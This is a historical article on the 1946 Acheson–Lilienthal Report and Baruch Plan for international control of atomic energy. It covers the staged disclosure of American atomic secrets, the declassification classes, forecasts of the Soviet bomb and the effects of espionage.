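# Staged disclosure of atomic secrets in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

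## The 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan were two versions of a 1946 American proposal to place atomic energy under an international body. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its monopoly to an Atomic Development Authority, which would own or manage every atomic activity in the world that could lead to a bomb. The United States would release its knowledge and transfer its plants in stages as international control took hold, and would keep its bombs until that control was working. The State Department published the report in March 1946, and Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. The Soviet Union rejected it. Talks continued without result until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

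### Why one plant can serve power and bombs

Atomic bombs and nuclear power stations draw their energy from the same process. When a neutron splits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, it releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Few materials can sustain this chain reaction. The two that mattered in 1946 were uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium, which forms when the more common uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor (then called a "pile"). A plant that separates out uranium-235 can supply a reactor or a bomb. A reactor that makes plutonium also produces heat that can generate electricity. Producing power and making bombs therefore required the same mines and plants until the last few steps.

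The American *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from this overlap. In the text reproduced by Atomic Archive, it describes peaceful and military development as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If each nation ran its own atomic industry and promised not to make bombs, other nations would have only that promise to rely on.

The United States had a small stock of bombs, the plants to make more, and the people who knew how to run them. In an October 1945 message to Congress, published by the Truman Library, President Harry Truman counted among the nation's assets "two vast industrial plants in Washington and Tennessee" and an organisation of scientists, engineers and skilled workers. The Washington State plant, Hanford, made plutonium, and the Tennessee plant, Oak Ridge, separated uranium. But Truman also told Congress that scientists were almost unanimous in thinking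 the essential theory was already widely known, and that they expected foreign research to catch up with American research in time.

Most of the officials who shaped the policy expected the American monopoly on the bomb to end. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that the basic science was international, that the bomb depended on the same industry every modernising country was trying to build, and that other governments had an overwhelming incentive to press ahead. It conceded that this was the most disputed part of its case, since some people argued that no other nation could match the accumulated American experience. The report also argued that the United States stood to lose more than most once others had the bomb, because its institutions and its reluctance to strike first would put it at a disadvantage in surprise attack. A 1946 American policy paper, included in the State Department's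 published records, concluded that American preeminence "will wane with the passage of time" and that the country should therefore act before other nations had weapons of their own.

A shrinking lead is a reason to bargain early, but also to release knowledge slowly, because anything released before controls exist shortens the lead further. Staged disclosure was an attempt to do both.

### How stages entered the diplomacy

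In his message of 3 October 1945, Truman distinguished between kinds of knowledge but set out no stages for disclosing them. He proposed talks, first with Britain and Canada and then with other nations, on the terms for exchanging scientific information. He assured Congress that these talks would not cover the manufacturing processes that led to the bomb.

Six weeks later, on 15 November, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, issued the Agreed Declaration (text at the Truman Library). They offered to exchange fundamental science at once with any nation that would reciprocate. They withheld detailed information on industrial use until there were "effective enforceable safeguards", because, they said, military and industrial work relied largely on the same methods. They called for a United Nations commission to draft proposals, and their eighth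 point asked that its work proceed "by separate stages", with each completed stage building the confidence needed for the next. They suggested starting with an exchange of scientists and scientific information, then moving to full knowledge of the world's raw materials.

That document left two difficulties unresolved. The leaders required each stage to be completed successfully before the next could begin, but did not say who would judge success. They also demanded effective safeguards before they would share industrial detail, yet acknowledged that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression, and did not specify how much protection would be enough.

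The Soviet Union joined the discussions at the Moscow conference of December 1945, where Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. Atomic energy was last on the agenda, at Soviet request. According to a participant's account in *Moscow Agreements*, a January 1946 press report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, the ministers discussed only the proposed commission and no technical or scientific matters.

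The American records show how the bargain took shape. Byrnes circulated a memorandum on 18 December, and a footnote to the State Department's minutes of that day's session shows that the memorandum's final paragraph was added on 20 December. According to the minutes of the sixth formal session, on 22 December, Molotov accepted the commission but wanted it attached to the UN Security Council and working "under its direction". The minutes of an informal meeting at noon the next day record that Byrnes agreed the commission should report to the Council. In return he asked for several changes, including the addition of the Agreed Declaration's further statement about how the commission's work should proceed. Molotov said he would have to consider this new suggestion and returned to who would direct the commission. Bevin offered a compromise under which the Council could instruct the commission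 on matters affecting security. That evening, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Joseph Stalin told Byrnes that the Soviet government had accepted nine-tenths of the American proposal and wanted only one-tenth for itself.

The final communiqué of 27 December included both points. It makes the commission accountable to the Security Council in matters affecting security, and it contains the sentence on separate stages, but without the sequence that the three leaders had suggested in November. Molotov concentrated on the Council and accepted the stages, so the result can fairly be called an exchange, although the minutes do not show him openly trading one point for the other. The copy of the communiqué that Washington cabled to General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters survives in Japan's National Diet Library.

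He persisted because of the veto, the power of each permanent member of the Security Council to block a decision. The General Assembly decided by majority, and most of its members leaned towards the United States. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the commission's tie to the Council allowed the Soviet Union to halt any commission action it objected to.

The General Assembly adopted the Moscow text unchanged, and without a dissenting vote, on 24 January 1946. Its resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with one representative from each of the eleven states on the Security Council and one from Canada. The commission was to make proposals on four subjects: the exchange of basic scientific information, control of atomic energy to keep its use peaceful, the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments, and safeguards "by way of inspection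 and other means". The resolution did not specify which of the four had to come first. Its sentence on stages referred to the work of the commission, which could only make recommendations. Governments could still disagree about whether that sentence also governed the order in which the United States would give up secrets, plants and bombs.

### The committee and the consultants

Byrnes now needed an American position, so in January 1946 he announced a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. The other four members had all dealt with the bomb during the war. Vannevar Bush had run the government's wartime scientific research; James Conant, the president of Harvard, had worked with him; General Leslie Groves had commanded the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb; and John McCloy had been Assistant Secretary of War.

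Acheson suggested that a second group study the technical side. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power enterprise, led this Board of Consultants. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos; Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone; Harry Winne, an engineer and vice president of General Electric; and Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto. Three of the five came from large companies and were used to running plants and networks, and the plan the board wrote somewhat resembles a corporate charter.

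The Board drafted its plan in about two months and revised it in meetings with the Acheson committee, which sent the result to Byrnes on 17 March 1946. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) quotes the Board describing its work "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin".

### The Atomic Development Authority

The Board first considered the obvious idea, a treaty banning the bomb and inspectors to enforce it, and unanimously concluded that it would not be a sufficient safeguard. Because peaceful and military work overlap, inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine to the finished material and judge the operator's intentions at each one. They would need to know as much as the operators did, since they could not look for a device whose principle they had never heard of. The Board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235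 by passing a gas through barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, keeping track of scientists and probably students.

The Board considered the human difficulties even more important. Able scientists would not want a career in policing. Foreign inspectors with special privileges would cause friction everywhere, including in the United States. The worst problem was that nations running their own dangerous plants would suspect each other, which would give them a motive to start secret programmes. The Board concluded that national rivalry would break any system that relied on inspection alone.

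The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed transferring the dangerous work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority, a UN agency with its own charter and an international staff. The Authority alone would mine uranium and thorium (a second possible source of atomic fuel), run the refineries, build and operate separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and research atomic explosives. It would also take ownership of Hanford and Oak Ridge. Nations and private firms could do the rest under licence, including most research, preparing radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and, after some years, running power reactors on fuel that the Authority had "denatured", or treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

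Ownership by the Authority would change what an inspector has to find. Under a ban that left plants in national hands, he would have to show that a lawful mine or reactor served an unlawful purpose, whereas under the Authority any mine or reactor of the forbidden kind would be a violation merely by existing. As the Board wrote in the report's chapter on the Authority's functions, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspection would still be needed, mainly to look for secret mining, and the Authority's engineers could do much of the other inspection work while running plants and advising licensees.

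The Board left some questions open, including how the Authority would pay for the ore it took over and where it should put its plants. Each plant would stand on some nation's soil and might tempt that nation to seize it. The Board wanted a "strategic balance" in the plants' locations, so that no country need fear its neighbour's share, and trusted that negotiators could work one out. It also acknowledged that new discoveries would shift the line between dangerous and safe activities, and gave the Authority the job of redrawing it.

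This design made disclosure unavoidable. The Board wrote that the Authority had to be "at least as well informed" as anyone who might try to evade it, and in 1946 the best-informed party was the United States. The Authority's international staff would need to learn how Hanford worked to run it, and how a bomb worked to police explosives research. The United States could choose when to share this knowledge, but the Authority could not function as proposed if the United States withheld it permanently.

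### From Baruch's speech to the end of the talks

In March 1946 Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents whom the Senate trusted, to negotiate the plan instead of the people who had worked it out. Baruch disliked that the report had been published because he feared it would reduce him to a "messenger boy". He kept most of its substance and added penalties that no veto could stop. Most of his team came from banking. Wu recounts that the members of the Acheson committee and the Board declined to serve under him, partly to stay free to object in public, and that one of Baruch's aides thought scientists too inflexible for politics.

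Across the table sat Andrei Gromyko, the Deputy Foreign Minister and Soviet representative on the Security Council. He answered Baruch's speech within five days with a draft treaty that would ban the bomb first and leave control for later. Neither government moved far from these opening positions. The main dates are:

- **3 October 1945.** Truman proposes international talks in his message to Congress.
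- **15 November 1945.** The United States, Britain and Canada issue the Agreed Declaration.
- **27 December 1945.** The Moscow communiqué brings in the Soviet Union.
- **24 January 1946.** The General Assembly creates the UN Atomic Energy Commission.
- **Late March 1946.** The State Department publishes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.
- **14 June 1946.** Baruch presents the American plan.
- **19 June 1946.** Gromyko presents the Soviet proposals. In July he rejects the American plan "either as a whole or in their separate parts".
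- **2 October 1946.** A scientific committee of the UN commission reports that it sees no technical reason why control could not work. The Soviet member calls the information behind this finding, most of it from American publications, limited and incomplete.
- **30 December 1946.** The commission approves its *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), largely on American lines, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain. Baruch and his staff then resign.
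- **March 1947.** The Security Council fails to agree on the report and sends the matter back.
- **September 1947.** The commission approves a second report. This time the Soviet Union votes against it and Poland abstains.
- **May 1948.** In a third report the commission declares an impasse. The Soviet Union vetoes a resolution in the Security Council to approve all three reports, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorses the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, which binds nobody.
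- **23 September 1949.** Truman announces that the Soviet Union has exploded an atomic device. The test had taken place on 29 August.
- **November 1949.** The General Assembly agrees to suspend the talks.

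## What the atomic secrets were and how much time each was worth

"The secret" of the atomic bomb was several kinds of knowledge, and the United States held some of them far more exclusively than others. The general scientific facts were fission (the splitting of nuclei) and the chain reaction. Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that the world had known these facts since 1939, if they were what senators meant by fundamental science. Theory added measurements and calculations, such as how readily a particular isotope (a variety of an element) absorbs neutrons, or how efficiently a weapon would explode. Industrial know-how was what engineers and operators had learned by building Hanford and Oak Ridge and getting them to run. Bomb design covered the weapon itself.

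In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson (1945) told Truman that scientists in many countries knew parts of the atomic bomb's discovery and production, but that few knew the whole process.

Americans disagreed about which part of the secret mattered most. According to the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the physicists thought the secret was the physics, which was not especially hard, while engineers like Groves thought it was the industrial plant and the logistics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sided with the engineers in early 1946. They described the secret as mainly scientific, industrial and engineering know-how, and stressed American management and the ability to make intricate equipment in quantity.

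The bombings of Japan had already revealed one valuable fact, that an atomic bomb could be made to work. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* counts Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information and Nagasaki as the second, because the Nagasaki bomb revealed that plutonium could be used. Groves conceded to the senators that the wartime decisions about which route to follow probably mattered less now that other countries knew the Americans had succeeded.

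### Knowledge, plants and ore

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (text at Atomic Archive) says the American monopoly rested on "two rather different things: knowledge, and physical facilities". Theory can be passed on in a conversation, a formula or a written note, and the United States could not take it back once it was shared. Moving or duplicating plants, ore and stockpiles would take years. The Board of Consultants was reassured mainly by the fact that if the plan collapsed halfway, Hanford, Oak Ridge and the bombs would still be on American soil, and the country's advantage would depend less and less on secrecy.

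Know-how is also knowledge, but it takes a long time to pass on. Groves told the senators that the pilot plant for Hanford had been like a newspaper headline without the story's three columns of text. At the electromagnetic plant, which separated uranium-235 with magnets, individual parts of the process worked well enough, but the best managers and advisers available needed many months to make the whole process run. Vince Houghton, a historian of intelligence, recounts in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* that Groves counted 12,000 construction drawings for the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. When the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, suggested that a country given every engineering detail could finish quickly, Groves answered that the United States would have to send its own labour to do the job.

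Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked Groves how long the United States would need to make a bomb if it lost every installation and kept only its experience. Groves said probably two years, compared with the almost three it had taken. His answer was offhand and assumed that nobody would interfere with him. It implies that complete knowledge, including know-how, would save the world's strongest industrial country about a year, while construction and production would still take the other two years.

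The United States and Britain had a secret near-monopoly on uranium ore. Gordin reports that the Combined Development Trust, the Anglo-American body through which Groves bought uranium, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Most people who made public forecasts about a Soviet bomb did not know this.

### The three classes of the declassification committee

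In November 1945 Groves asked seven scientists, led by his adviser Richard Tolman, to recommend which Manhattan Project secrets the government should release. One of them was Oppenheimer, who joined the Board two months later. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed documents for release, described their work in *Physics Today* in 1950. He dates their first report to 17 November, but the Board called the version it read a December report.

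The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could protect the United States for long. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty. It favoured releasing an item if people outside the project largely knew it already, if they could find it out with a little theory or minor experiments, or if it would advance American science and industry. Against release it weighed harm to the country's military security, to its position in international discussions and to its patents. It then sorted the project's knowledge into three classes:

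| Class | When to release it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Immediately | General-purpose instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, medical research |
| Two | At a date that depends on international events | Nuclear properties of critical isotopes, theory and operation of units that produce bomb material, theories of weapon efficiency |
| Three | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war | Weapon design, production data, key technological achievements, sizes of stockpiles |

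These classes do not match the division into facts, theory, know-how and design. Class Two combined theory with some knowledge of how production units operate. Class Three included the number of bombs in the stockpile, which would not help anyone build a bomb but would show a rival how strong the United States was. The committee put such figures there so that the President and Congress could decide on the disclosure of military policy.

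The Board went through the committee's lists and asked what delegates to the UN Atomic Energy Commission would need to know. Delegates had to understand the American proposals, judge the safeguards, weigh alternatives, and know enough about the field to recognise that the Americans were not holding back anything relevant. The Board found that many of the necessary facts were already public and many others were in Class One. The rest were in Class Two and made up perhaps a third of its items. According to the Board, the secret items were theoretical and descriptive, largely concerned peaceful uses, and contained "almost nothing of know-how". The delegates needed nothing from Class Three, which the plan would release only in its later stages.

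The Board also pointed out that Tolman's committee had recommended eventually releasing Class Two for the sake of American security, without assuming any international agreement. On that view, telling the negotiators would only bring forward a release the United States had reason to make anyway. Disclosing the Class One items would give away even less, because the government was about to publish them. Groves approved the committee's recommendations on 12 March 1946, and by the end of the year his reviewers had declassified about 500 documents, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a page from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. But "a third of Class Two" is a count of items and a poor measure of their value, because one accurate nuclear measurement might save a rival more work than a dozen general descriptions.

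### How a year comes off a five-year programme

The best-known estimate of that value is in the letter that Acheson (1946) and the four other members of his committee sent to Byrnes with the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They wrote that if a nation had the industry, scientists and raw materials to produce atomic weapons within five years, the first disclosures might shorten that period "by as much as a year". They seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain or Canada could manage a five-year programme, and they thought the same disclosures would not appreciably shorten a considerably longer one.

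The Board was more cautious and did not think anyone could reliably estimate the saving, which might be insignificant or "a year or so". The saving depended on the rival's plans and on how much the rival already knew, and the Board had no information about either.

It did explain how theory saves time. A rival who knows the theory can drop unworkable approaches before spending money on them. He can also settle design features earlier. For example, if he knows how readily plutonium splits, he can estimate how much a bomb needs, and therefore how large a reactor to build. And he can run steps in parallel instead of in order, starting on the plant while the laboratory is still checking the measurements.

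This mechanism also suggests why disclosure would save a long programme so little time. Groves told the Senate that a serious rival would need about two years to learn enough basic science to begin developing plants. Suppose the plants and the bomb then take three more years, for a total of five. If the first disclosures save half of the scientific work, the total falls to four. Now suppose the same country needs fifteen years because it is short of ore and precision machinery. Its scientists will finish their two years of work long before the plants are ready, so early disclosure hardly changes the date. This holds only where materials or industry cause the delay, and a country that was slow because it had few physicists would gain more.

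### Forecasts of the American lead

The value of a year to the United States depended on how many years it had. Gordin compares many of the forecasts made at the time. Others appear in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, a memorandum to Truman from the acting Secretary of War, Robert Patterson; *The Manhattan Project*, Atomic Archive's history of the programme; and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study published by the CIA.

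| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | American and British lead of three or four years at most | Atomic Archive |
| Experts advising Stimson | September 1945 | Soviet bomb in 4 to 20 years without American help | Patterson |
| Groves, at the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | Gordin |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | Gordin |
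| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy, 5 to 7 with foreign help | Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | Gordin |
| American intelligence analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | Steury |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant came closest with an estimate of four years, which ends in 1948 if counted from their memorandum and in 1949 if counted from the first American bomb. Gordin finds similar vagueness throughout the debate. Forecasters rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so people could go on saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

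These forecasts were also less independent than they look. The Joint Chiefs gave five to seven years with outside help and fifteen to twenty without it, the same figures Groves had given the Senate. Their planners had consulted him, as commanding general of the Manhattan District, before writing the paper. At the hearing, McMahon asked Groves whether his estimate was a pure guess. Groves said it was his guess, based on what the work had taken the United States, and added that the true figure might be forty or fifty years.

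He had consulted industrialists in May and June 1945, and Houghton reports what they told him. An official of the chemical company DuPont said that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like Hanford. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought a gaseous diffusion plant would take them at least ten years without American knowledge, including five to develop the barrier that separates the uranium. But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, estimated at least four or five years for a plant like Hanford if the Soviets already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that, with captured German specialists, they might have an electromagnetic plant fully working in as little as three years. A country needs only one of these routes to make a bomb, so the forecast should be based on the quickest. Bucher's estimate meant that a Soviet plant might be in full operation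 as early as the middle of 1948. According to OSTI, the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists who discussed postwar policy with the industrialists, put the American lead in production facilities at three to ten years. Groves came away more confident that the lead would be long. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb within a decade even with complete American blueprints.

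Gordin notes that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait. Groves, for example, knew about the uranium and about everything that had gone wrong at Oak Ridge. But the predictions did not divide neatly between generals and physicists. Oppenheimer, a physicist, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later called this a bad guess.

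### The Smyth Report, Soviet espionage and the test of 1949

The United States deliberately disclosed some of its atomic knowledge within a week of Hiroshima. On 12 August 1945, the War Department published a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. Officials thought that publishing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret. The Smyth Report described the sites and laboratories and, as the Nuclear Museum summarises it, the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction, but it left out how to construct a bomb.

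Quist reproduces the rules that governed the contents of the Smyth Report. One rule allowed Smyth to include an item that bore on bomb production if fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Officials were therefore already judging information by how long a rival would need to discover it seven months before the Acheson committee's letter.

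Spies passed on much more. David Holloway, writing in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), describes a Soviet intelligence report based on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British mission. The report described in detail the design of the plutonium bomb that the Americans tested in New Mexico in July 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, and Yuli Khariton, who led its weapon design, based the first Soviet bomb on that description. Weapon design was in Class Three, which the American plan would have released last. Kurchatov's wartime memoranda also show that he had followed American work closely and used it to guide his own research.

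Accounts differ on how many years espionage saved the Soviet bomb program. Soviet intelligence veterans have called their material a short cut to the bomb. In *Atomic Espionage and Its Soviet "Witnesses"*, Zubok counters with Khariton's statement that the stolen material still required an enormous amount of work before his physicists could use it. Khariton had his own achievement to defend. But even Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which had reason to claim more credit, said in 1994 that espionage had "played only a subsidiary role".

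Gordin concludes that the obstacles Groves had predicted, including the shortage of uranium and run-down heavy industry, slowed the Soviet programme most. Soviet physicists had begun working out the science in the middle of the war. Groves had not allowed for Stalin's willingness to force the whole economy towards a bomb, search Central Asia for uranium and strip factories from Eastern and Central Europe. Zubok notes that Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no resources.

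American analysts misjudged the Soviet ore supply in particular. According to Steury, they relied on prewar geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union had too little uranium for a large programme. The Soviet Union did have to use poor ore, some of it only one or two per cent uranium, but by 1946 it was mining usable deposits in the Urals. From December 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported shipments of very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium. The shipments reached 30 tons a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The analysts still trusted the geological surveys, and on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they repeated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Steury adds that they had made no allowance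 for published information, espionage, German scientists or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

The Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima, which matches the Acheson committee's five-year programme minus the one year it thought disclosure could save. The match proves little, because Soviet scientists had started before 1945 and had received far more than the committee proposed to disclose. Nobody can know how long they would have taken without the spies.

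### What the withheld information was still worth in mid-1946

The theory that the Americans proposed to give the negotiators was probably worth much less than a year to the Soviet Union by the time Baruch spoke. Kurchatov's team had a detailed description of a working bomb, and a lack of uranium and plants was holding it back more than physics was. The theory may still have had some value. In November 1945 Soviet intelligence had sent a physicist to Copenhagen with questions for Niels Bohr that Kurchatov and his colleagues had prepared, so Moscow still wanted some answers, or at least confirmation of those it had.

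Know-how kept more of its value, because stolen documents cannot train a plant's operators. Groves's two Senate forecasts imply that foreign machinery and engineering help would save a rival roughly ten years. That estimate was much too high, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, less than four years after he testified, but such help would still have eased the worst Soviet shortages. Theory also kept its full value for countries without spies in the project. Bethe and Seitz had considered France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as possible makers of a bomb.

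American officials could have known some of this. They had no agents inside the Soviet Union and could not tell how far Kurchatov had got, and the reports from Bitterfeld began only months after Baruch's speech. But Gordin writes that Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet penetration of his project and seems to have left it out of his forecasts. Disclosure would give the Soviets little if they had already stolen the information, so even a suspicion of serious leaks was a reason to lower the one-year figure. The uranium monopoly was another reason, since a country short of ore would have had a slow programme, and the Acheson committee said the first disclosures would hardly speed up a programme of that kind. Groves knew about both the Soviet penetration and the uranium monopoly when he signed the committee's letter.

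The more serious mistake was in the forecasts of how long the American lead would last. A government that expects to stay ahead for fifteen years can release its knowledge slowly and wait to see whether controls work. When the Acheson committee sent its letter, the United States had less than three and a half years of its lead left.

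## The four stages of disclosure in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In the letter containing its one-year estimate, the Acheson committee also told Byrnes when the later disclosures would follow. It said the United States could release the information required by the plan in steps. The committee named four points as a minimum and expected further study to suggest more. It tied each point to an event and matched the information to the work that event would begin.

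| Event | Information released | Information still withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Governments discuss the plan in the United Nations and in national legislatures | What people need to judge whether the proposals would work | Most of the remaining science, know-how, construction of the bomb |
| Governments found the Authority | Most of the remaining science | Know-how, construction of the bomb |
| The Authority is ready to enter industrial production | Technology and know-how for running the plants | Construction of the bomb |
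| The Authority is ready to take on research into explosives | Construction of the bomb | Nothing |

Physical things would move in a similar order, from raw materials to industrial production and then to explosives. The report's final section, reproduced by Atomic Archive, lists the American holdings that negotiators would have to schedule very carefully: the country's ore, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the bombs, the stocks of fissionable material not yet denatured, and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The United States would have to stop some of this work and transfer some to the Authority, and other countries would gain counterparts to the rest.

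The committee gave no date for the end of bomb manufacture. It told Byrnes that the plan required the United States to stop at some stage, but not when it made the proposal or when the Authority opened, and that the American government would have to choose the moment through its own constitutional processes. The plan implied a latest date, because once the Authority owned Hanford and Oak Ridge, the United States could make bombs only from material it had already stockpiled. But the date of that transfer was also open to negotiation, so a foreign government reading the letter in 1946 could not tell whether American production would continue for two years or ten.

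The first disclosure would have had the widest audience. The committee expected the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the Security Council, the General Assembly and the national legislatures to need the information. Information shared with parliaments in dozens of countries would not stay secret, so this disclosure would have come close to publication. Byrnes had said that nothing in the UN resolution compelled the United States to produce any information for the commission. The Board agreed, but replied that the commission could not begin its task without the information.

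In a sense, the first disclosure began with the report itself. In its official edition, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote that security had prevented them from giving every fact they had considered, but that readers had enough to judge their conclusions. Delegates to the commission would still need more information, including the items from Class Two.

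Keeping disclosure within agreed limits would also have depended on the scientists involved. Officials could sort documents into classes, but a physicist answering questions in person might find it hard to stay within those limits. In the spring of 1946 American scientists were pressing for direct discussions with their Soviet colleagues. In a telegram of 28 April, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, expressed his fear that the Americans would arrive in a spirit of "high-minded altruism" and tell the Soviet delegation more than Washington wanted, unless the government took careful precautions.

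### Steps with a fixed order and steps open to bargaining

The four points leave open how long each stage would last and who would decide that it was over. The Board approached this by separating the steps that had to come in a particular order for the plan to work from those for which it saw "a wide range of schedules" that would work equally well. The choice among these schedules would mainly affect whether nations accepted the plan. The Board called the two considerations operability (whether the plan would do its job once in force) and acceptability (whether governments would agree to it).

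Control of raw materials had to come first for the plan to work. No country can make a bomb without uranium, and an Authority that took over reactors before mines would not know how much ore was going elsewhere. The Authority would need a geological survey that was reliable without being prohibitively difficult, and its geologists would need to enter territory that governments might prefer to keep closed. The Board called access both a technical and a political problem. It acknowledged that the charter, the treaty founding the Authority, might at first limit the Authority's freedom to change how much ore each country held.

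Some smaller tasks could begin at the same time. The Board wanted the Authority to open laboratories, make contact with national and private research institutions, and permit the use of radioactive tracers and small research reactors. It also suggested that the Authority might need an interim system for recording what went on in the American production plants. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the schedule of Tolman's declassification committee, which had put production data in Class Three, the last to be released. Anyone who knew how much plutonium Hanford made each month could estimate how many bombs the United States was able to build.

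The Board outlined several conditions for the larger transfers but did not choose between them. The charter could forbid a step until a given number of years had passed, or until the Authority's work on raw materials was effective enough. It could also require the Authority itself to certify that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before it moved on.

Starting each stage on a calendar date would require nobody's judgement, but the date would arrive even if the ore survey had failed. A standard of effectiveness would prevent a stage from starting too early, if the parties could agree on how to measure it. Certification would leave the decision to the Authority's own staff, who would probably be eager to get on with building reactors, and the United States would have to accept their judgement. Neither the Agreed Declaration of November 1945 nor the Board settled who would judge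 a stage complete.

### Whether a schedule can work if nobody accepts it

The Board held that the sequence and timing of the American withdrawal might decide whether other nations accepted control, but "will not affect its operability". This distinction let the Board's five members, who had technical and business experience, describe what a working system required and leave questions about other governments' motives to diplomats. The diplomats also knew what they could safely trade. The ore survey had to come first, but they could negotiate when Los Alamos changed hands, for example in the third year or the eighth.

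In one sense, a schedule that nobody accepts does not work, because an Authority without members has no mines to survey. The Board could fairly reply that a plan can be well designed even if nations reject it, but acceptance is then a separate condition that the plan also has to meet.

The distinction is harder to maintain after governments have signed because, on the Board's own reasoning, a badly timed schedule could then damage the system's operation as well as its appeal. A long transition in which the United States went on making bombs would give other nations much the same motive to cheat that had led the Board to reject inspection alone. A government that had signed reluctantly could also delay the ore survey, which the Board said everything else depended on, just by being slow with travel permits.

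It is easier to defend the narrower claim that technical needs rule out some schedules and negotiators have to choose among the rest. But there may have been no schedule within the technical limits that would satisfy both Washington and Moscow, and the Board did not argue that there was. It said that nobody could yet solve such problems, because they depended on the motives of the participating governments and on the politics surrounding the talks.

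### How fast the Authority had to learn

Under the Board's rule, every member nation had to give the Authority all its information on a field, "practical as well as theoretical", when the Authority began operations in that field. In 1946 this obligation would have fallen mostly on the United States. Members did not have to disclose the information before then, so if the charter postponed the Authority's research on explosives, the United States could keep its weapon technology to itself until that research began.

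The Board's schedule differs slightly from the one in the committee's letter, because the Board sorted information by field, while the committee sorted it by kind, with science first, then know-how, then the bomb. The Board put raw materials first, so the Authority would need practical knowledge of finding and mining ore as soon as it started work, when the committee expected it to do without know-how. It would presumably also need to know what the Combined Development Trust had learned while secretly buying up uranium.

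The need to plan would also bring some releases forward. The Board pointed out that the Authority would need time for plans and research before it could build reactors or develop power, and that it had to have the relevant information early enough to make this work effective. If the charter had the Authority start building reactors in its fifth year, for example, and the design work took two years, its engineers would need to know what the Americans had learned at Hanford by the end of the second year. The committee wrote that the Authority should have this knowledge "by the time" it was ready for industrial production, which allows for an early release, but the committee did not specify how early.

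These requirements led the Board to the idea of "a minimum rate of disclosure". The nations would negotiate what the Authority would do at each stage and when. Once they had agreed, anyone could work out the latest date by which the Authority needed each body of knowledge, and the United States would be committed to supplying it in full by then, though it could do so sooner. This was one of the most valuable promises in the report for other countries, since it bound the United States to a timetable instead of leaving disclosure to its goodwill.

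However, the strength of the promise depended on what triggered each stage. If a stage began on a fixed date, everyone would know in advance when the United States owed the information. If it began only when the Authority certified that it controlled raw materials, a dispute over access to mines in one country could delay the certification and everything the United States owed the Authority. The minimum rate of disclosure would then be zero until the dispute ended.

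The Board admitted that the first disclosures could help a government acting in bad faith to speed up its weapons programme, and regarded this risk as inherent in any international control. But it warned that a "too cautious release of information" might prevent the Authority from "ever coming to life".

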